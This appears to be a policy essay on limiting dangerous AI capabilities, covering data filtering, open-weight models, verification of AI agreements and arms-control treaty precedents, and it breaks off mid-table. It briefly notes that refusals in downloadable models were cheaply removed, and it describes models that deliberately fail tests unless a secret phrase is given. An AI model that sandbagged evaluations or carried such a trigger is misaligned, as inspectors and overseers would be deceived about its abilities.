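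In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), after using a series of filters to remove text related to biological threats from the training data. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did no worse on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker might, by training the filtered models on as many as 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats over 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance. Safeguards that developers add after training, such as unlearning, have rarely lasted more than a few dozen such steps.

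This is good evidence that a developer can remove knowledge so that it is hard to restore, but weaker evidence that useful related knowledge remains. A model can do well on tests of history and arithmetic after losing the virology that a vaccine researcher needs. The models were also small by 2026 standards. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best against a person who doesn't know what to look for, and less well when the model can look things up.

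For hacking, removal looks much less promising, because defenders use the same skill as attackers. A developer could try to keep a model's ability to repair flaws and remove its ability to find them, but it would be keeping the weaker ability. The Hacker News (2026) describes research in which language models were good at finding many kinds of flaw, but on average 53.9% of their patches failed to fix the flaw, introduced a new one, or did both.

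### When anyone can download the model

Every condition in Daybreak depends on the model running on computers that OpenAI or its partners control. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights (parameters) anyone can download. The developer can't check who uses downloaded copies, log what they ask or withdraw their access.

Built-in refusals are also unreliable in a model that people can download. The owner of a copy can often switch off filters by changing a few lines of code, as people did with early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Refusals learned in training are harder to remove, but Clifford cites a study in which researchers undid them in several of Meta's Llama models for less than $200. Anderljung and Hazell add in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their paper, that a developer can't undo an open release even if severe harm follows. This is why resistance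 to further training matters so much in the filtering experiment. A safeguard that survives 10,000 steps of further training is still useful in a downloaded model, though someone who pays for more training may be able to remove it.

Restrictions on closed models therefore become less effective as open models catch up. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models on average. That estimate is a year old and describes general ability, so it may not hold for hacking or biology, but it gives a rough idea of the gap. As more criminals turn to open models, the vetting rule's score in the worked example falls from 8 towards zero, while the burden on honest users stays the same.

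According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays a TechCrunch report, some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue already put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. They have a point about Astra. OpenAI said on 1 September that Blue users would get Astra's advanced abilities after the first testers, but at the end of November most of them still had the public version's refusals. If open models trail by about three months, a delay of that length uses up most of the defenders' advantage. OpenAI can answer that it gave Blue users other models with fewer refusals in the meantime, and that a mistake with Astra could do more damage than the delay.

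### Using the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that governments should plan for dangerous capabilities to spread. She is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model files and building safeguards into the models. Toner accepts most of their premises, including that AI may make mass-casualty attacks much easier and that a single one could be catastrophic, but she rejects the conclusion that only strict and lasting control of access can prevent such attacks.

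Toner's reason is that any given ability takes less computation to achieve each year, which also weakens a fixed limit on training computation. A rule about the most advanced systems can focus on a few enormous computing centres, because the newest model always needs a great deal of computation. But most of the AI capability bans under discussion restrict a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, and have to cover more people every year. Toner observes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster will often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in the soil of a large garden were enough and inspectors had to watch anyone who had one.

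Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, governments and companies can see what criminals will soon be able to do and prepare for it. She suggests helping power and water companies rebuild their computer security, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She would also accept some restrictions to lengthen the buffer, such as delaying the open release of a new capability.

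Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a related argument that societies usually adapt to new risks, citing declines in pedestrian road accidents and in the number of smokers. Those examples also count against the argument, since both changes took decades.

A few months may not be enough time for Toner's strategy to work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's position is strongest here, because nearly complete preparations can still fail against one attack that kills thousands of people. Toner grants that progress may be too fast for her strategy. She also worries that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She still thinks permanent control would be the wrong aim, because it would become more invasive and less effective every year. Another objection is that defenders will always have newer models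 than attackers, so governments should simply protect that lead. Toner thinks this can help in some cases, but a better model doesn't protect a power company that hasn't installed the repairs.

How well her strategy works probably depends on the harm. Software companies can repair a flaw and distribute the repair within days. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber scanned the core of the Linux operating system and prepared patches for 948 potential flaws at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,300 each. Getting hospitals and water companies to install such patches is slower. Vaccines take much longer, and three months would allow little more than stockpiling masks and tightening the checks on DNA orders. There is therefore a stronger case for keeping biological capabilities out of open models as long as possible, perhaps by filtering their training data, even if that only delays them.

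Toner finds that many supporters of strict control, when pressed, want little more than a delay of a year or two before open release, and she agrees with them on that. A ban based on this view would forbid the open release of a named capability for a fixed period but give vetted defenders access from the first day. If defenders had to wait for an exception, they would lose the time the ban was meant to give them.

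## Checking compliance when lawful and unlawful work look alike

If a ban exempts vaccine makers and security testers, violators can pass off forbidden work as permitted work, because the two can look the same. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that how much this matters depends on the technology. They point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with a civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why states have limited warships and rockets but not cyber weapons. They think two properties of a technology explain much of the difference.

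*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It is high when the two versions look different, come from different production lines, operate in different places and take a long time to convert from one to the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship by its heavy guns and armour, but a fermenter looks the same whether it holds beer, vaccine or anthrax.

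*Integration* is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection would reveal. An inspector in a uranium enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks, but an inspector counting battleships in a shipyard also sees the other vessels under construction.

States that want to limit a weapon need enough information to catch cheats, but inspections can also expose secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Low distinguishability means that they need more inspection, and high integration makes each inspection more dangerous to the host. Vaynman and Volpe combine the two properties into four zones:

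| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Permissive zone: long-range rockets since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Detection problem: nuclear and chemical technology |
| Many uses | Disclosure problem: lasers, warships, aircraft | Dead zone: cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970 |

A technology can move between zones. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Because the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still launched from well-known open pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

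By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on such weapons, and that the information disclosed in inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

### The record, and who scored it

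Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. Several changed zones over time, which gave 29 episodes. For each episode, they scored the two properties from historical evidence and recorded whether states reached an agreement and how they monitored it.

States reached agreements in both permissive episodes and in all sixteen where disclosure was the only problem, although in three of the sixteen the victors in a war imposed the limits on the losers. This group includes the protocol on blinding lasers, which no inspectors check. Where detection was the only problem, states reached agreements in three of six episodes, including those on nuclear and chemical technology. In the dead zone, they reached one agreement in five episodes, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.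 States have discussed limits on cyber weapons but never agreed on any.

Nuclear technology shows how states can accept intrusive inspection. An American official noted in 1967 that outsiders could often find a nuclear plant but could rarely tell what went on inside. West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal its nuclear know-how, but it didn't mention any risk to other military secrets. It also expected to benefit from inspections showing Moscow that it wasn't secretly building a bomb.

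Vaynman and Volpe score 23 episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it, five as neutral and none as counting against it. A result this clean calls for some caution because they chose the categories and scored the cases themselves. For example, they count motor vehicles as strong support because no agreement limits them, but few governments are likely to have wanted a treaty on trucks. They score lasers high on distinguishability because military and civilian lasers look different in use. But the blinding laser protocol separates one kind of military laser from another, and an inspector would find those much harder to tell apart.

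Vaynman and Volpe also ask what obstacles a technology adds when everything else, including politics, is equal. They don't claim to predict which treaties states will sign. Two rivals may fail to limit an easily monitored weapon simply because one of them is ahead.

### Inspectors in chemical plants

Chemical and biological technology get the same scores because both are hard to tell apart from civilian work and have few uses as weapons but very many in industry. Yet international inspectors visit chemical plants and not biological laboratories. The scores can't explain this difference, so Vaynman and Volpe look in their appendix at whether governments worried more about military or commercial secrets. That is reasonable history, but it means they already knew the outcome when they placed the two technologies in different zones.

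Someone has to enter a chemical plant to know what it makes. The nerve agent sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, colourless liquids. When talks on a complete ban on chemical weapons began in 1980, Western governments insisted on mandatory inspections, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. The negotiators then had to protect trade secrets at thousands of civilian plants, as well as military sites unrelated to chemical weapons.

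Their solution was *managed access*. Inspectors can enter any site, but the host may lock away documents, cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers. The host may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. A company can therefore keep a catalyst secret while showing that it isn't making sarin.

The chemical industry helped write these procedures. Companies in many countries already had government inspectors in their plants, and by the 1990s the technology was so mature and widespread that competitors had little to learn from a visit.

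Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention check what a country has declared. If a member suspects a hidden site, it can demand a challenge inspection, which the OPCW's executive council can stop only by a three-quarters vote. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy under OPCW supervision. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. Inspectors had overseen the destruction of a large arsenal without showing that nothing was left.

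### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification provisions because they would have required inspections that the Soviet Union would not accept. The United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons, which it thought had little military use, and it assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the treaty gave them no right to visit the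 site, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the UN Security Council.

The best evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That year Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits soon stopped, partly because Russia would not open its military laboratories.

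Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better than one with such compliance problems. This seems too harsh. The treaty didn't restrain the Soviet Union, but other countries had abandoned such weapons or never built them, and without a ban they would have had less reason to stay disarmed once they learned of the Soviet work.

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. By the spring of 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. In July the United States rejected it, saying it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. A review conference was suspended over the issue that December, and when it resumed in November 2002 the members agreed only to hold yearly meetings.

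The two American objections, that the visits would reveal too little and that they would reveal too much, can both be true for a technology in the dead zone. Any inspection light enough for a drug company to accept may be too light to expose a weapons programme. Biotechnology companies opposed inspections much more strongly than chemical companies had, because they were still making discoveries that a rival could copy.

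Members of the Biological Weapons Convention reopened discussion of compliance and verification in December 2022, when they included both topics in the work of a new group on strengthening the convention. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with the help of an AI verification system. The main gap remains the lack of an independent inspection body. The convention had 189 parties and no such body in November 2026, according to Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, an article for the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and equipment.

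### Why AI looks like the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They think military and civilian systems will look alike from outside and only the code will show what a system is for, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. But because armies and companies will use AI in so many products, even limited access could reveal secrets about other weapons or commercial software. They don't expect this problem to disappear once governments understand AI better.

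They suggest that states limit behaviour instead of possession, because others can observe behaviour through its effects. One precedent is a 1989 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union barred their forces from using lasers in ways that could injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment. Neither side had to count the other's lasers, because the victims would notice a breach.

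Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that such a rule, like any ban on a use, lets states respond only after the damage is done, but they think this risk may be tolerable. A rule about behaviour also depends on identifying who was responsible, which victims of cyberattacks often can't do.

### Watching the chips

Other researchers think inspectors could avoid much of this problem by monitoring the computers that train and run AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, considers rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would check that a state has described its declared computing accurately and has no large-scale undeclared computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers similar material. The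 table summarises the main methods from both reports.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Chips that disappear from a declared data centre | Chips smuggled away before the first count, and what the counted chips are doing |
| Data-centre monitoring | Power use or data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Forbidden training disguised as lawful work |
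| Attested workloads | False claims about what a chip ran | Work on older chips, and records forged with a stolen key |
| Inspection | Missing chips, and declared work that inspectors can't reproduce | Undeclared sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation, including secret sites | A secret that a few loyal people keep |

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory because they think this is more reliable than searching for hidden data centres. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, whereas someone cheating could spread one training run over many buildings. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras. Future chips might report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. Each chip would identify itself with a secret key,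 and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Counting a data centre's chips doesn't show what they are doing, but the centre could keep a register of its work and show that too little computing time is left over for a forbidden run. Suppose a centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Inspectors confirm the use of 6.9 million, which leaves 300,000 unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is enough time for about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. If the limit is 10²⁴, the centre can't have broken it alone, but three such centres working together could have carried out about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained time across the whole country, including at small data centres.

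Inspectors could confirm an entry in the register by repeating part of the work and comparing the results. They would need a computing centre that both governments trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Power meters are less intrusive, but their readings alone probably can't distinguish lawful from unlawful work if a government is trying to deceive the inspectors.

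Another option is to make the forbidden work impractical. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange a lot of data, while a chip answering a user's question sends out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example 128 at a time, with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. The group could still answer questions but could hardly take part in a larger training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to see any code.

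*Attested workloads* would reveal the most about what a chip does. The chip, or a secure device attached to it, would keep a signed record of the programs and models the chip ran, which the inspectors' software could check without showing it to a person. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but it has unsolved technical problems. A government might also suspect that a foreign supplier had hidden a weakness in the chip.

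Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these programmes work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The Soviet case supports this view, since Pasechnik revealed what satellites could not, but only 17 years after his government signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

Both reports are cautiously optimistic, but most of their methods don't yet exist in a form that could withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues say a state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology. Vaynman and Volpe's theory suggests that this is the weakest part of Scher and Thiergart's case, because states refuse access when a technology is part of everything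 else they do.

The proposals weaken the theory's prediction for very large training runs. A cluster of thousands of chips is easier to find than a line of code, and an inspector may be able to measure its computation without examining the model. Vaynman and Volpe left semiconductors and high-performance computers out of their data because neither is a weapon by itself, so the data don't show what happens when states try to control a weapon through its components.

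But the methods are much better suited to enforcing a limit on computation than a ban on a capability. A group that downloads a model and fine-tunes it for hacking may need only a few chips for a few days, which is below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to monitor.

### Better monitoring, better spying

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than a seismologist's calculation. The treaty signed that year left underground tests legal.

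*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with this story and argues that AI would make the problem worse. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, gives the example of an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size in advance and let monitors check it. He assumes that both countries want early warning of what the other is doing, which may not be true of a country that expects a lasting advantage from getting ahead.

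The monitors would need records of chip use, which would contain more than evidence of compliance. Over several months, they might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could gather computing power in a crisis. Even a short report could reveal a lot when combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers. The monitoring state could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

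Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears spying hands over less data, so the other side is less sure that the first is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis helps monitors detect cheating, but it can also make an agreement harder to reach because it helps them learn things they weren't supposed to know.

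Daley's main remedy is *filterability*, which means designing the monitoring to reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible. The inspected state must also be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. The limited sample analysis in chemical inspections is a simple version of this and shows that the loop isn't inevitable, although chemical companies had fewer valuable secrets in the 1990s than AI companies have now. Daley says nobody has yet shown that filtering would work for advanced computing against a hostile state.

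Daley also wants both sides to test possible verification methods together before they negotiate. They would agree in advance which kinds of cheating to simulate, then publish how often each method failed. Opponents could still exaggerate a small risk, but they would have to address the measured results. The scientists who developed the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty spent two decades on similar work, and Daley thinks AI is moving too fast to take that long.

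Once an agreement is in force, monitors also need to detect violations quickly, because if they discover a forbidden training run after it has finished, somebody may already have copied the model. Daley therefore wants checks during training and an agreed series of penalties. He accepts that "we will not prove the negative" and aims to detect serious cheating early enough to respond.

### Can a test show that a capability is absent?

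To verify a ban on an AI capability, inspectors would have to prove that a model can't do something. The model failing a test would be only weak evidence of that, though a single success would prove that it has the capability.

Compliance is hard to check partly because tests can miss rare successes. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 300 failures, a tester can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. But a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would pass the same test about three times out of four. A criminal who could check the results and tried 1,000 times with that model would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

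Even this calculation assumes that the criminal is no better than the tester at getting results from the model. But someone may later find a better prompt, connect the model to a new tool or train it further. Repeating the tester's method more times would not show what the model can do with these new methods.

A state could also cheat on the test by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses, or by training a model to fail dangerous tasks unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. According to Scher and Thiergart, secure hardware could detect a substituted model by confirming that the tested model is the one in use, without letting the testers copy it. This check wouldn't reveal a secret phrase. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing models is still young, so inspectors may be unable to verify many important properties even if they solve the security problems.

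Negotiators could define a compliant model as one that fails an agreed set of tasks after testers have spent an agreed amount of time, money and further training on it. Inspectors could verify that, much as chemical inspectors can report that their samples contained no listed chemical. But Baker and colleagues warn that verifying a score doesn't show that the score addresses the original worry. Someone with more time or money than the testers might still get the model to do the tasks, so negotiators would have to decide how large a safety margin to leave.

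Inspectors could also examine how a developer made the model. If attested records showed that the training data contained no detailed material on biological weapons, a poor score on a biology test would be more convincing evidence that the model lacks this knowledge, because it would have had little opportunity to learn it. The developer would have to let the inspectors' software search its training data, which is among its most valuable secrets. Like data filtering, this approach would help less with hacking.

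## States that join in part, stay out or leave

Inspections cover only the states that have agreed to them. Within limits, treaty law allows a government that dislikes a ban to accept only part of it, stay out, or join and later leave.

### Choosing among protocols

The CCW, whose protocols cover blinding lasers and incendiary weapons, makes partial acceptance easy. Article 4 (reproduced on the website of RESDAL, a Latin American network of defence researchers) requires a state to accept "any two or more" of the protocols when it joins and lets it add others at any time. One of the two can be Protocol I, even though hardly any army wanted the weapons it bans, which wound with fragments that X-rays can't detect.

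The table shows how many states have accepted each protocol and when five military powers did so. The totals come from UNODA's March 2025 list and the UN's treaty records, which also give the dates.

| Protocol | Parties | United States | Russia | China | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: undetectable fragments | 121 | 24 Mar 1995 | 10 Jun 1982 | 7 Apr 1982 | 1 Mar 1984 | 22 Mar 1995 |
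| II: mines and booby traps | 96 | 24 Mar 1995 | 10 Jun 1982 | 7 Apr 1982 | 1 Mar 1984 | 22 Mar 1995 |
| II as amended in 1996 | 106 | 24 May 1999 | 2 Mar 2005 | 4 Nov 1998 | 2 Sep 1999 | 30 Oct 2000 |
| III: incendiary weapons | 117 | 21 Jan 2009 | 10 Jun 1982 | 7 Apr 1982 | 1 Mar 1984 | Not accepted |
| IV: blinding lasers | 111 | 21 Jan 2009 | 9 Sep 1999 | 4 Nov 1998 | 2 Sep 1999 | 30 Oct 2000 |
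| V: explosive remnants of war | 99 | 21 Jan 2009 | 21 Jul 2008 | 10 Jun 2010 | 18 May 2005 | Not accepted |

All five powers accepted the ban on blinding lasers, but the United States, which had helped negotiate the text, took more than 13 years to do so. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes* contains a declaration the United States made when it joined, that others may judge a commander's precautions only by the information the commander reasonably had at the time.

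Israel has been the most selective of the five. It joined in 1995 with Protocols I and II only, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1995). It later accepted the amended rules on mines and the laser ban, but never Protocol III, on incendiary weapons. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocole relatif aux restes explosifs de guerre* also does not list Israel as a party to Protocol V, on clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Staying out of Protocol III matters less for white phosphorus smoke shells, which fall outside that protocol's definition of incendiary weapons, than for weapons designed to burn. Only the general law of war restricts Israel's use of those weapons in cities.

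A state can also join a protocol but exclude a provision it objects to. When the United States accepted Protocol III in 2009, it reserved the right to use incendiary weapons against military targets among civilians if it judged that they would harm civilians less than other weapons would. It explained that it had in mind unusual targets, such as a biological weapons plant where only great heat would destroy the toxins. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* records objections from at least ten European governments. Denmark welcomed the US explanation but objected because the reservation was so broad. Germany objected that a military commander would decide whether the rule applied.

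The objections probably changed little. Under the Vienna Convention, if a state objects to a reservation but keeps the treaty in force with the reserving state, the disputed rule doesn't apply between them to the extent of the reservation. The reserving state therefore gets most of what it wanted. Finland tried to avoid this result by declaring the reservation "without legal effect" between itself and the United States, which would leave the United States fully bound, but no court has decided whether such a declaration works. A government that joined a ban on AI hacking tools could copy the American wording and reserve the right to shut down an enemy's power station with an AI system if it judged that a bomb would kill more people.

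The reservations on mines are more varied. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* shows that the United States and Israel reserved the right to use certain devices to destroy food or drink that enemy troops are likely to use. China and Russia postponed compliance with technical rules that make mines easier to detect and require them to destroy or deactivate themselves. The protocol allowed a delay of up to nine years from its entry into force, a period that ended in December 2007. India's entries list no reservations.

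The Mine Ban Treaty permits no reservations, yet it has 162 members, more than any CCW protocol. But none of the five powers in the table has joined it, while all five accepted the CCW's milder rules on mines. Those rules also lack inspections, although the United States had wanted an effective way to verify compliance, according to a US Senate report. If negotiators wrote separate AI protocols on biological weapons and on hacking, the leading states might similarly join the first and stay out of the second.

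### A right to reply with gas

Some reservations make a ban depend on what the enemy does. France, Britain and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol on condition that it bound them only towards other members, and only until an enemy or one of its allies broke it. Other countries copied these reservations. This turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first. The protocol did not forbid possession, so armies kept large stocks of gas for retaliation.

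In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both had gas ready, but neither used it on the battlefield against the other, probably in part because each expected retaliation. Japan, which had signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, used gas in China, which had little ability to retaliate. The conditional promise seems to have protected countries that could retaliate much better than those that couldn't.

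The United States ratified the Geneva Protocol only in 1975 and reserved the right to retaliate with gas, but not with biological weapons. Many states have since withdrawn such reservations. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bars its members from retaliating with chemical weapons. Israel has signed but not ratified that convention, so its 1969 reservation to the Geneva Protocol still matters.

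A similar reservation to an AI ban would let a state keep a forbidden hacking model in storage as a deterrent. The threat of retaliation could restrain a government that expects its victim to identify it as the attacker. It would do little to deter a criminal group, which might also try to steal the stored model.

### A treaty that waits for named states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's drafters tried to prevent partial membership by letting the treaty take effect only after 44 named states had ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, so the list covers nearly every state that could have built a bomb at the time.

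The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it. In late 2025, nine of those ratifications were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it wanted to match the American position. The US Senate had voted the treaty down in 1999, by 51 votes to 48. India objected from the beginning that the list pressured it to join a treaty it opposed. It blocked the text in the negotiating conference, so other states had to take it to the UN General Assembly.

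The rule protects a state from giving up tests while a rival continues, but it also gives each of the 44 states a veto. The treaty has still had some effect. Its monitoring stations are working, and in the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, only North Korea announced a nuclear explosion. Several governments that refuse to be bound by the treaty have found it in their interest not to test.

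An AI agreement that took effect only after the United States and China had both ratified it would resemble the test ban. Neither country would have to stop first, but the Senate or the Chinese leadership could delay the agreement for everyone else for decades. The Mine Ban Treaty needed ratification by any 40 states, and it took effect within 15 months of opening for signature, without the countries that had the largest armies.

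### Why the large armies stayed out

The 35 states outside the Mine Ban Treaty include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas. In 1997 the United States asked for an exception for the mines that help defend South Korea, and withdrew from the final talks when it didn't get one. China and India say they need mines to defend their long land borders, and Israel also cites border defence. China had already complained when it signed the CCW that the original rules on mines did not adequately protect an invaded state's right to defend itself. In its declaration on the amended rules, Russia said it wants the frontier itself to count as the marking of a minefield's edge in places where armed intruders repeatedly try to cross.

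The five powers also stay outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions. According to the charity Humanity & Inclusion (2026), all five are among the 18 states that make these weapons or reserve the right to. The Pentagon argued in 2008 that an army without cluster munitions would have to fire more large shells and could do more damage to civilians. Russia considers cluster munitions lawful if soldiers use them properly.

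These reasons differ in detail, but they all come down to an expectation of needing the weapon.

### Whether a ban changes what outsiders do

Supporters of the two treaties argue that a ban makes a weapon shameful even for states that refuse to join. A good deal of evidence from the mine treaty's first 25 years supports them. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen still did or kept the option. Legal trade in them had almost stopped. American forces are known to have used them only once after the 1991 Gulf War, in Afghanistan in 2002.

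But the American restraint rested on policy, and presidents kept changing it. Barack Obama limited the use of mines to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but approved supplying mines to Ukraine in 2024. The second Trump administration dropped the limit again in 2025. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the campaigners' yearly report, *Landmine Monitor 2026*, on images that suggest American aircraft scattered anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. The monitor describes this as only a possibility, and the treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines in any case.

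Other outsiders have been less restrained. The monitor reports new use of mines by Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia.

Casualty figures are harder to interpret. The monitor's researchers recorded about 25 people killed or injured a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. For 2025 they recorded 6,929, or about 19 a day, of whom 84% were civilians. According to Human Rights Watch, that was the highest total since 2020.

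Half of the casualties in 2025 were in two countries outside the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria. Syria's total rose by more than half because refugees were returning to contaminated land. Afghanistan, with almost 500, had the most of any treaty member. The figures also include casualties from shells and other explosives left over from war. Because they depend on old wars, people's movements and the quality of reporting as well as on who obeys the ban, neither the early fall nor the later rise is strong evidence by itself of the treaty's effect.

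The difference between members and outsiders is clearer for cluster munitions. The campaigners' yearly report, as summarised by Mines Action Canada (2026), finds no confirmed case of a state using, producing or transferring them after it joined. Forty-two members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. In the latest period the report covers, five states used cluster munitions, all non-members: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine.

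Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine. The yearly total was over 1,100 in 2022 and a few hundred in each of the next two years. Most of the 2025 casualties were hit during attacks, so the total mostly reflects how Russia and Ukraine, neither of which has joined the ban on these weapons, were fighting their war.

The production of cluster munitions is the best evidence that stigma once influenced states outside the ban, and that this influence can fade. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. In 2020 Israel said that its last known manufacturer had stopped too. Mines Action Canada reports that Israel has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense. The United States also announced at least seven transfers of cluster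 munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

Outsiders probably showed much of this restraint because they did not need the weapons. Between 1991 and 2022 the American army mostly fought weaker opponents from the air and had little use for minefields, and the large transfers began when Ukraine ran short of artillery shells. But a ban can also affect what an army can do when the need returns. Even simple weapons such as mines take time to replace once nobody makes them, and factory closures are partly why the United States had to send old stocks and buy from Israel.

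### Leaving

If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention generally lets a state leave only if the other members agree, the drafters meant to allow it, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Most arms treaties have an exit clause. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, the mine and cluster munition treaties six months, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons a year.

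The departures of 2025 and 2026 followed the rules:

| State | Treaty | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
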